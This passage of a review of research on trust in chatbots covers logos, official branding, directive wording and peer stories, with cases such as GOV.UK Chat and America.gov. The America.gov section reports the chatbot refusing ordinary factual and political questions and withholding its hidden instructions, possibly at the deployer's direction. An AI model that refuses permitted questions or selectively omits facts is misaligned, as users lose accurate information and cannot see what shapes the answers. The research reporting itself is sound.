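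People's existing trust in institutions predicted their trustworthiness ratings far better than the logos and cautions did. The researchers measured this trust by asking about doctors, scientists, universities, the NHS and the drug industry, among others. In the first experiment, the logos and cautions alone explained 0.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding institutional trust raised the figure to 9.1%. Among those who had first chosen monitoring, people with more institutional trust were also more likely to switch to surgery after seeing the tool, but trust did not predict switches from surgery to monitoring. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the doctor was steering them towards surgery, or that trusting people were more willing to believe the estimated benefit.

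Recchia and colleagues consider these results consistent with trust transfer, but the published figures provide little evidence that the logos were responsible. Each extra point of institutional trust went with a trustworthiness rating 0.39 points higher. The figure was also 0.39 when the analysis included only people who had seen a logo, so it must have been about the same for those who had seen none. In the model above, c is clearly positive but d appears to be close to zero. People who trusted institutions more seem to have trusted the tool more whether or not they saw a logo. However, the comparison uses trust in institutions generally, and the result might differ for trust in the particular institution whose logo was shown.

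The logos affected how people explained their decisions. Participants divided the weight they had given the tool among its numbers, its data, its algorithm, the institutions behind it and anything else. In the international experiment, the institutions received 22.6% of the weight with the Cambridge logo, 21.8% with the NHS logo, 19.3% with GlaxoSmithKline's and 16.5% with none. The effect was stronger in the UK, where people knew these institutions better. But the total weight people gave the tool did not change reliably, so the institutions' extra share came from the other categories. Perhaps people find it easier to credit an institution whose name they have just seen.

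The cautions had almost no effect on trust either. In the international experiment, average trust in the tool was 5.08 without a caution and 4.95 with the statement that the estimates were less well tested. This suggests that a hospital can be open about uncertainty without losing patients' trust, but also that patients may not notice when an estimate is weak. Recchia and colleagues suggest that such warnings may have to explicitly call the evidence "low" quality.

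In the pilot, the logos and the cautions seemed to interact, but the attention check was flawed. The researchers asked participants whether they had seen any logos and excluded those who answered wrongly, but the question was harder for people who had seen none. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral check, the interaction disappeared.

These findings may understate how much a logo affects trust in a chatbot. Participants knew the scenario was invented, and those who found it less realistic trusted the tool less. In every condition, the scenario also had a doctor show them the tool, so someone people already trust had vouched for it and the logo could add less. A logo might matter more to a person who opens a chatbot alone at home.

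### More trust in a campus chatbot than in ChatGPT

Some of the most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from a German university that gave its students and staff a chatbot in its own colours. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 of them in spring 2025. The main comparison was among the 116 who used both the campus chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, although users of the campus chatbot could switch to other models. Participants rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

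| Average rating | Campus chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 |

Participants said they noticed fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in the campus chatbot, a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They did not report being any less careful with it, but the questions about caution did not form a reliable scale, so this finding is weak.

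Hannig and colleagues tested whether the campus chatbot really made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT. They asked both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The campus chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. In another test, the systems had to recognise hallucinations in 10,000 examples, and the campus chatbot did slightly better (71.9% correct, against 70.1%).

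The researchers conclude that users' impressions may not match the facts, and that the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat may have made people less alert. The benchmark results don't support the idea that the campus chatbot was more truthful, but they don't show that it was less truthful either, since a gap of six answers in 50 could easily be due to chance. Also, TruthfulQA consists of trick questions, whereas these users mostly wanted help with writing and finding information.

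The survey cannot show that the university's logo was responsible for any of these differences, because the two chatbots differed in many other ways:

- ChatGPT displayed a reminder that it can make mistakes under every chat, while the campus chatbot had a warning only on its login page.
- The university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU, so lower privacy concerns were at least partly justified.
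- It also set the model to give its most predictable answers, offered training sessions and showed users how much of their monthly allowance remained.
- People used the campus chatbot almost entirely for work or study, and ChatGPT for private purposes as well.

Any or all of these could have affected the ratings. Rating two products side by side may also have encouraged people to look for differences. When Hannig and colleagues compared 70 people who used only the campus chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, the groups still differed in noticed hallucinations but no longer in trust. To isolate the logo's effect, a university would have to give everyone the same chatbot, show the logo to a random half of them, and include some wrong answers to see who followed them.

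### Whether trust in the institution increases the effect

Hannig and colleagues also fitted the model described above, with the type of chatbot in place of the emblem. For a person with average trust in the university, trust was 0.53 points higher for the campus chatbot than for ChatGPT (b). Each additional point of trust in the university went with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT (c), a product unconnected to the university. The gap between the two chatbots was only 0.07 points wider for each additional point of trust in the university (d), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). As with the cancer tool, people who trusted the institution seem to have been more trusting in general.

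A survey in China had a different result. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, asked 405 people who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products to rate DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT. They measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, an emotional bond with it. They also asked how much people trusted the government, mainly in its handling of AI. The table gives the estimates for people whose trust in the government was one standard deviation below and above the average.

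| Trust in government | Type of trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| High | Cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Low | Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's advantage grew with trust in government, as trust transfer would predict. For each additional point of trust in government, the advantage rose by about d = 0.14 for cognitive trust and 0.22 for affective trust. The German estimate of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.23, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. With 116 participants, the German survey could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in China.

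The Chinese study provides only indirect evidence about emblems. DeepSeek is a company's product and doesn't carry the government's emblem, so any trust transferred from the government would have to come from DeepSeek being Chinese and subject to Chinese regulation. People who trust the government's AI policies may also be more patriotic and like DeepSeek for that reason. The two chatbots also differ in how well they handle Chinese, and ChatGPT is hard to reach from mainland China without special software. Huang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether trust in government came first.

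Reputation may also matter less once people know a product well. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a study of university students, found that ChatGPT's reputation did not significantly predict trust in it. The strongest predictors were its perceived expertise and perceived ethical risks. Reputation could still affect trust indirectly if students think ChatGPT is expert partly because it is famous. An emblem should therefore be most likely to increase trust among new users, who have no experience with the product to go by.

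### Overconfidence in GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service worried that people would trust its chatbot too much, whereas most deployers worry about too little trust. In 2023 it invited 1,000 people to try an early version of GOV.UK Chat. Its report, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), states that nearly 70% of those who answered a survey found the responses useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a government website and a few contained hallucinations. Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

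GOV.UK Chat retrieves government pages that seem relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The answer can be wrong even if every page is correct, for example if the model leaves out a condition. Some users believed that the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. They extended their trust in pages written by civil servants to answers that no civil servant had read. Vira instead matched each question to one of about 100 common concerns and replied with a prepared answer. Its developers could read every answer in advance, so the university's name was better evidence of the quality of the answers.

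Users' overconfidence had other sources besides the brand. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes two other mistaken beliefs: that answers would be wrong only if users asked badly, and that users could spot any errors. People could believe either of these about any chatbot. The trials had no version without the GOV.UK name, so there is no way to tell how much of the overconfidence the name caused.

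The designers responded partly by weakening the link with GOV.UK. In testing, users had taken the website's crown logo as a sign that the chatbot was trustworthy. The designers gave the chatbot its own look, with a friendly avatar and the label "experimental", so that people would not expect it to be as dependable as the website. They also added links under each answer to the pages it drew on.

Warnings were harder to get right. Neither a short text on the start page nor a separate page that users saw before they began worked well enough. The team then moved the warning into the chat, as a series of timed messages explaining that all chatbots of this kind can present false information confidently. Users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of participants understood that the answers could be wrong. This was much higher than in earlier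 tests, but the team had worded the question differently in those tests, which may account for part of the improvement. People who know that a chatbot can be wrong may still follow its wrong answers.

Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 users and a smaller one in the GOV.UK app with 641. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The standard is strict, and many of the answers marked inaccurate were incomplete rather than false. In reply to a reader's comment, the lead product manager said the team had cut the app's introduction to three messages: what the chatbot is for, that users should double-check its answers, and how the government uses their conversations. The service quietly opened the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14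 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had used it.

Confidence in GOV.UK Chat is more justified now than in 2023 because its answers are better. But the published pilot results cover accuracy and satisfaction, not how often people followed wrong answers, so it is unclear whether users have become better at catching errors or just see fewer of them.

### Who decides what an official chatbot will answer

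The US government launched its own chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and answers questions about federal services and information. Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that President Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

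Journalists quickly noticed that America.gov, Trump's new AI website, contradicted the president. Asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, it answered that federal sources did not show fraud that changed the outcome. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It then said it couldn't answer political questions, and gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

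The next day, the chatbot's answers varied from one user to another. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused that morning to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time her article appeared, Lotz was getting that answer too. The chatbot also continued to contradict Trump on other subjects. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it cited official statistics to reject his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

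The cause of the refusals is not known, although the headline on Weissert's article blames the White House. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. A former federal technology official told Lotz that questions about the election might be close to the limit of what the models treat as too political, so whether they answered would depend partly on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and the site sometimes reuses stored answers for up to two hours.

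Whatever happened in this case, the government, as the chatbot's deployer, could use hidden instructions to decide which subjects it avoided. Users of America.gov could not see the chatbot's instructions. When Lotz asked for them, the chatbot refused to share them, and the agency responsible did not immediately reply to her questions. An official emblem connects a chatbot's answers to federal records, which many people have good reason to trust, but it also means that politicians with an interest in the answers can influence which of those records people hear about.

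Measures of trust can easily miss this kind of influence. Calibrated trust compares how often people follow right answers with how often they follow wrong ones, so refusals do not count. A chatbot could score well by answering only safe questions, always correctly, and leaving out whatever its deployer found embarrassing. Users who trust the institution may be the least likely to notice these omissions. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the Chinese government see limits on what domestic chatbots will say as protection rather than a fault, although the researchers measured trust and not reactions to such limits.

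America.gov currently only answers questions, but the government plans a new version for early 2027 that will let people complete forms and applications, including enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. If the site becomes the main way to reach such services, people may have to rely on it whether or not they trust the administration.

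## Directive wording and resistance to being told what to do

The official version of the ASHAs' vaccination answer carries an emblem, cites guidelines and uses the word "must". "Must" is directive wording, which tells the user what to do instead of informing or suggesting. If health workers follow the official version more often than the neutral one, any of these three features could be responsible.

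### Four ways to sound authoritative

A message can sound authoritative because it contains a command, a claim of expertise, a claim of official standing or a confident tone. These features often occur together, as when a hospital consultant tells a patient to stop smoking, but a chatbot's designers can use them in any combination. The table shows versions of advice about a baby who missed the BCG vaccine at birth, changing one feature at a time.

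| What is added | Wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A baby who missed BCG at birth can have it in the first year. |
| Command | A baby missed BCG at birth? You must arrange it in the first year. |
| Expertise | Specialists in childhood vaccines wrote this answer. A baby who missed BCG at birth can have it in the first year. |
| Official standing | The Health Department issued this answer. A baby who missed BCG at birth can have it in the first year. |
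| Confidence | A baby who missed BCG at birth can definitely have it in the first year. There is no doubt about this. |

If specialists really wrote the answer, the schedule is more likely to be correct. Some laws forbid a chatbot to claim a professional licence it doesn't have. Official standing is different, because a department can be entitled to set rules for ASHAs even when it is wrong about the medicine. A chatbot's confidence is evidence that its answer is correct only if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

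A command is not evidence that the advice is right. But "must" can either give an order or report an existing duty, as in "ASHAs must record every birth". A health worker learns something about the rules of her job only if she reads it as reporting a duty.

### Why people obey

The best-known evidence that people follow orders comes from an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts how he brought 40 men to Yale University for what they thought was a study of learning. Each man acted as a teacher and had to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the learner and the experimenter were hired men playing their parts. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue". According to the British Psychological Society, 26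 of the 40 continued to the highest shock level.

The experimenter could not punish anyone who walked out, but besides giving commands, he had the standing of a famous university, appeared to be a scientist and never sounded unsure. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed to the end. Eight factors affected obedience, including how directive the experimenter was, how legitimate he seemed and how far he was from the participant. But the team had rated each version on 14 properties, and 21 versions are not many for separating the effects of those properties.

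In experiments published in 1974, Leonard Bickman varied the speaker's apparent status while keeping the command the same. Men dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and told them, for example, to pick up a paper bag or give a stranger a coin for a parking meter. People complied most with the guard, although guards have no authority to make people give away money. They complied about as often when he walked away and could not see them, so fear of punishment probably had little effect.

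### Why people resist

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something are motivated to defend that freedom when it seems threatened. He called this motivation reactance and used it to explain why orders fail. Someone who reads "you must not eat chips" may feel that the message takes a choice away from her. She becomes angry, thinks of arguments against the advice, and may eat the chips to prove that she can.

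The theory applies only to freedoms that people think they have. Few health workers think they are free to choose the age at which a baby is vaccinated, so an ASHA might accept "must" about the BCG schedule without irritation but resent it in advice about how to talk to a family she has known for years.

### Orders from a machine that cannot punish

Neither theory requires the speaker to be able to punish. Milgram's and Bickman's findings suggest that "you must" will work if users think the chatbot speaks for someone entitled to give them orders. An ASHA who sees the Health Department's emblem may take the command as the department's own. The same words from an unbranded app should add little, because no legitimate authority is behind them.

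Reactance theory predicts that a command will backfire where users think the decision is theirs. It is less clear whether an order from a machine should provoke them more than one from a person. A machine that can't enforce its orders is not much of a threat, but people may find it presumptuous. Experiments have produced mixed results. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, cite one on diet in which commanding language aroused more reactance as plain text than from a robot with gestures and expressions. In another, on saving energy and similar behaviour, reactance was greater when the source seemed more like a social being.

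In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues had participants do the tedious job of changing computer file extensions by hand, supervised by either a person or a small humanoid robot. When participants wanted to stop, the supervisor urged them on with phrases like those in Milgram's obedience experiments. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), a researcher's own account, reports that 86% obeyed the person for the full 80 minutes and 46% obeyed the robot. Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, but they had carried on anyway.

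*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) also found that people obeyed humans for longer. Civilians kept at a dull task for an average of 21.5 minutes under a human coach and for less than ten under a robot. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) found no difference when a robot took the experimenter's place in Milgram's procedure. In both conditions, 90% of participants reached the tenth switch, or 150 volts, where ethical rules now require such studies to stop, according to Science in Poland. Because nearly everyone obeyed up to that point, the experiment could hardly have detected greater obedience to a human.

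It is uncertain what makes a robot seem entitled to give orders. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) varied the robot's body in the file-changing task and found no effect on obedience. They suggest that its perceived status as an authority matters more, but experiments on robots' status have had mixed results. In one with 32 people, described in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, a robot offered help with a set of tasks. It was less persuasive when the researchers presented it as in charge, with control over participants' rewards and penalties, than when they presented it as an assistant. In another, mentioned in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter.

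In most of these studies, a university had provided the robot and told people to work with it. Participants may have been obeying the researchers through the robot, much as an ASHA might obey her department through a chatbot. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that gives orders without the backing of a person or institution.

### Direct and polite feedback

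Cox and colleagues tested directive wording on 158 adults in the United States. Each participant imagined being someone who had resolved to behave better and was about to lapse. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat healthily but now wanted a large fast-food meal. The participant told a chatbot what they planned to do, and the chatbot tried to correct the plan. Everyone did this twice, once for a personal matter (diet, sleep or money) and once for a social one (travel, water use or voting).

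The chatbot used one of three styles. The direct version told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version made suggestions, with phrases such as "have you considered". The third version used what the researchers call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seems to let its disapproval slip and then corrects itself. For example, it might start to call a large television "less necessary" and then change this to "large". Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans.

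| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Plan unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

These results fit reactance theory well. The direct chatbot made people angrier than the polite one, seemed more threatening to their freedom and persuaded fewer of them. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", but admitted that its advice was correct. Some people particularly disliked being told to vote, and the direct chatbot was less persuasive on social matters than on personal ones (2.39 versus 2.84). However, average anger was low in every group, and some people found the polite chatbot bland, condescending or too soft.

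However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the command, because the researchers also told the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, while the other two were free to do so. A polite reply could mention that a meal with more vegetables might be healthier, whereas the direct one only told people to eat vegetables. Cox and colleagues point out that participants complained about the style and not about missing reasons, but people don't always know what persuaded them. The figures for changed plans are also less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated 316 answers as independent even though each person gave two.

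An experiment in Hashemi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving* (2025), found that direct language did not significantly affect users' reactance to a chatbot's advice (estimated effect 0.24, p = 0.11) or their intention to follow it (p = 0.98). Users asked whether a particular season was a good time to visit a destination, and the chatbot agreed or disagreed with them in direct or indirect language. The thesis is inconsistent about the sample size, but the test statistics imply 154 people. Its discussion concludes that direct speech increases resistance, although the effect was not significant. Agreeing with the user had a much larger effect, lowering reactance by 0.88.

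The two experiments' results may differ because Cox and colleagues' chatbot contradicted every participant's plan. People may find a blunt reply irritating mainly when it is also unwelcome. Hashemi did not find that directness mattered more when the chatbot disagreed, but an experiment with that sample size could easily fail to detect such an effect. If contradiction is the main cause of reactance, an ASHA who asks when to give a vaccine should not mind a direct answer, since she probably has no plan that it would contradict.

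### Formal language and a confident tone

Official notices usually sound formal, but formal language doesn't have to contain commands. In another experiment in Hashemi's thesis, with 452 people from the UK and the US, a chatbot gave advice about travel or online security in either formal or informal language, and its cartoon figure wore either a suit and tie or a hoodie.

People who read the formal language were more willing to follow the advice, although the style explained only about 4% of the variation in their answers. The suit slightly increased reactance but had no effect on willingness (p = 0.76), even though participants clearly saw it as more formal than the hoodie. Users of a text chatbot may pay more attention to its words than to a drawing of its clothes.

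Participants in Hashemi's experiment thought the formal chatbot showed more "negative politeness", linguists' term for keeping a respectful distance and not imposing, and those who perceived more of it felt less reactance. Hashemi suggests that formal language seemed authoritative and credible, but the experiment didn't measure perceived authority. If formality works through politeness, its benefit is more like that of Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot than that of an order. The estimates need checking because the thesis prints the same coefficient and confidence interval for two different steps in this chain of effects.

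A chatbot's confident tone had no detectable effect on people's behaviour in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 360 people spent three minutes with a chatbot that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The researchers instructed half of the chatbots to sound authoritative by making statements instead of asking questions and by saying "we" more than "I". They instructed the other half to sound apologetic and hesitant. The chatbots also varied in how optimistic and how emotional they were.

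Authoritative chatbots did not raise significantly more or less money than submissive ones, and participants did not trust them more. Participants rated the submissive chatbots as slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, but this difference was only borderline significant.

Tone may still matter despite these results, because many people couldn't tell the styles apart. When the researchers asked a separate group of 193 people to identify the chatbot's style, only 59% correctly judged how authoritative it was. For the chatbots that were both submissive and optimistic, fewer than a quarter did, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. An automated word count also found no significant difference in expressions of certainty. The instructions had mostly changed how often the chatbot said "I".

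Stronger contrasts might have had an effect. Genç and colleagues cite two studies in which an assertive tone affected how many factual errors people thought a language model's answer contained. Cox and colleagues cite another in which people trusted chatbots with a highly authoritative style more than less authoritative ones. A chatbot may gain credibility by sounding sure of its facts and still lose cooperation by giving orders, so confident tone and directive wording are worth testing separately.

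### Following wrong instructions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment that, unlike most of these, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Clinicians and other respondents decided whether to call the police to an emergency, with help from an AI system. For some of them, the system was biased and more often recommended calling the police than an unbiased one did. The system gave either a prescriptive recommendation, which told them what to do, or a descriptive flag, which warned only of a risk of violence.

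Both groups of respondents tended to follow the biased system when it told them what to do, but their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk. Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased system, which raised the odds that they would call the police by a factor of 1.57. The researchers suggest that a flag leaves people free to correct the system's mistakes.

The directive version was harder to resist here, contrary to what reactance theory would predict. One difference is that respondents were deciding on somebody else's behalf, not defending their own choices about dinner or television. The flag also left them to judge what to do, since a risk of violence doesn't settle whether to call the police. By contrast, "BCG is due at birth" and "give BCG at birth" call for the same action in a vaccination schedule, so replacing commands with information may protect health workers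 less than it protected these respondents.

People may also follow instructions that they doubt. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who did not work in cybersecurity to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them secure it. They had to choose a password, configure a firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock.

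Participants believed they were testing a helpful new product. For the first three tasks the chatbot gave mostly sound advice, but for the last two the researchers secretly replaced it with one trained to give bad advice. For example, the replacement recommended using passwords of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. The order of the tasks varied, so different people received bad advice on different subjects.

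Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, although they trusted the bad chatbot less often than the good one. The researchers counted 34 cases of trust and 8 of distrust with the good chatbot, compared with 11 and 17 with the bad one. Trust went unrecorded in the other two cases with the bad chatbot. Even if participants followed the advice in both of those cases and in all 11 cases of trust, at least three of the 16 cases must have involved someone who distrusted the chatbot. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers classified middling trust ratings partly by what the participant had done and may have counted some reluctant followers as trusting.

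One woman said she didn't know whether she could trust the password advice, then made a password from the names of a pet and someone she knew. Another followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness" because she had no experience of her own to rely on. People resisted more when they understood the risk. Most of those whom the chatbot told to turn off the screen lock recognised this as bad advice, while extra antivirus programs sounded like sensible protection. Some also trusted the chatbot more because it directed them to the right menu, though this was no evidence that they should change the setting.

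The chatbot's wording did not vary, so the experiment can't show that commands caused this compliance. Participants had no internet access, had nobody else to ask, and knew that researchers were watching. Their written tasks included instructions to consult the chatbot and finish the job "based on the advice" it gave, and one man said he trusted it because he "was told to use it". Participants may have been obeying the imaginary employer or the real researchers, with the chatbot only supplying the details.

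## Stories about peers

A peer story gives advice by describing what a person like the user did. Some researchers call this narrative identity framing. The version of the ASHAs' vaccination answer that names Radhika is an example. Unlike a majority claim, a peer story describes one person and does not show how common that person's behaviour is.

A peer story, like a customer review, describes one person's experience. But customers decide to write their reviews, and readers can usually compare a review with others, while a chatbot or its deployer chooses a peer story because it supports the advice. In an invented autobiography, the chatbot presents the experience as its own, for example by describing how it learned to enjoy running.

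Some of the peer stories that chatbots tell do not meet the definition of a story used in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), which requires a beginning, a middle and an end, with characters and a conflict. For example, a sentence in which a peer named Radhika passes on the BCG vaccine schedule has a character but no events. Most research on persuasive stories has studied longer ones, such as articles and films, so its findings may not apply to a chatbot's one-sentence example.

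### One colleague or 81% of them

In Wadhwa and colleagues' materials, the correct majority answer about the family that resists a birth in a health facility is that 81% of ASHAs in the block keep counselling. The peer version is that one ASHA at the user's own primary health centre kept counselling.

If both statements are true, the first is much stronger evidence. Suppose an ASHA thinks continuing and stopping are equally likely to be right, and each of her colleagues independently makes the right choice with a probability of 0.6. Learning that one colleague continued raises the probability that continuing is right from 50% to 60%. Learning that 13 of the block's 16 ASHAs (81%) continued raises it to 98%, because ten more continued than stopped, and each of those ten multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which multiplies them by about 58 in total. Real colleagues share training and supervisors,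 so their choices are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

How the adviser picked the colleague also matters. Three of the 16 ASHAs in this example stopped counselling, so a chatbot could truthfully tell a story about one of them. In a group that size, somebody will almost always have done the wrong thing. An adviser looking for a story to fit the advice will therefore find one whether the advice is right or wrong, so a true story chosen this way is almost worthless as evidence.

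According to Freling (2014), standard models of good decision-making imply that people should ignore an anecdote when statistics contradict it, because the statistics come from a larger sample. People rarely do so, and this is sometimes reasonable, because a story can contain information that a percentage leaves out. For example, the colleague who continued might have brought along a neighbour who had given birth at the facility, and the reader could try the same thing.

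### How a story might persuade

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that readers can become so absorbed in a story that they pay little attention to anything else, a state they called transportation. Oschatz and Marker explain that absorbed readers may not notice an attempt to persuade them, so they don't think of counterarguments. A story could then avoid the reactance that a command provokes.

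*ARGUS* (2026) fits this account. It analysed posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Posts that aroused more curiosity and suspense tended to be more persuasive, while more surprising posts tended to be less so. These are only correlations, and people who write suspenseful posts may also have better arguments. The story about Radhika is also only one sentence long, which leaves little room for suspense.

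Identification is a response to the character rather than the plot. The reader adopts the character's point of view and goals, and comes to trust her. Similarity between reader and character should make this easier. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) suggests that facing the same obstacle may matter more than sharing broad traits such as age or personality. If so, an ASHA who deals with hostile families might identify more with a nurse who does too than with another ASHA whose families always agree.

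A reader can also learn by example. Reading how someone else handled a problem can make her more confident that she could handle it too, which psychologists call self-efficacy. A plain account of what worked might be enough to build this confidence, even if the reader is not absorbed in it.

The last proposed mechanism, less fear of judgement, affects whether people ask a question at all. One ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues that she had once typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. When she asked her supervisor how to correct it, he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. She liked the peer chatbot because it described other ASHAs who had made similar mistakes. Another said she would feel judged if she asked a doctor or the official chatbot about menstruation or family planning, but not if she asked the peer chatbot. Both women were commenting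 on mock-ups, so their comments don't establish that they would ask a real chatbot more questions.

Researchers could separate the four mechanisms by changing one part of a story at a time.

| Change | Mechanism that predicts a difference |
|---|---|
| Make the plot more suspenseful but keep the colleague and her solution | Absorption |
| Replace the colleague with someone whose circumstances are unlike the reader's | Identification |
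| Leave out how the colleague solved the problem | Learning by example |
| Let users choose what to ask, including embarrassing questions | Lower fear of judgement |

In the last test, the peer chatbot should get more embarrassing questions than a neutral one, but not more questions about routine matters. The second test is not entirely clear-cut, because people may also learn more readily from someone like themselves. It would help to check whether readers remember and use the colleague's method.

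Oschatz and Marker had enough comparable studies to estimate the contribution of only one of the four, absorption. In their model, stories were more absorbing than other messages by 0.21 standardised units, and each unit of absorption was associated with 0.05 units more persuasion. Multiplying these gives about 0.01, less than a tenth of the stories' total advantage of 0.14. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from something else, although the estimate has low statistical power and people who already agree with a story may get absorbed in it more easily.

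### How persuasive stories are

Estimates of how well stories persuade depend heavily on what the stories are compared with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, included studies that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a non-story message on the same subject. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, pooled 25 studies of health messages. An early meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues pooled 15 comparisons of examples with statistics. The table converts their results to standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring stories.

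| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Beliefs | 0.35 |
| | Attitudes | 0.39 |
| | Intentions | 0.35 |
| | Behaviour (five studies) | 0.47 |
| Shen, Sheer and Li | All outcomes | 0.13 |
| Oschatz and Marker | All outcomes, immediately | 0.14 |
| | All outcomes, later | 0.16 |
| Allen and colleagues | All outcomes | −0.20 |

The figures of 0.13 to 0.16 are the most relevant to a chatbot's designer, because the chatbot will give an answer either way and the designer is choosing whether to put it in a story. The effect is small but seems to last. Oschatz and Marker's follow-ups measured people between one day and six months after they encountered the message, and stories still had an advantage, including on behaviour (0.15, from four studies). The similar average for norm messages in the 89 health trials almost vanished after correction for unpublished failures.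 Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of this problem in the later measurements, but 14 studies are too few to rule it out.

Stories may have less effect in a text chatbot. Shen, Sheer and Li found significant effects for stories in audio and video but not in print. They also found that stories helped with messages about preventing or detecting disease, but not with messages urging people to give something up. The vaccination advice an ASHA reads in a chatbot is about prevention, so stories might help, but the text format might weaken their effect.

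Oschatz and Marker found that stories had almost no immediate advantage in changing beliefs (0.02) but a larger one in changing intentions (0.16). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. If these findings are right, a story should do little to convince an ASHA of a fact, such as that BCG is due at birth, but it could do more to persuade her to visit a hostile family again.

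Stories and statistics also seem to suit different situations. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected someone else. A patient with chest pain meets all three conditions for anecdotes. An ASHA's questions are about health but mostly concern other people, so the analysis gives no clear prediction for her.

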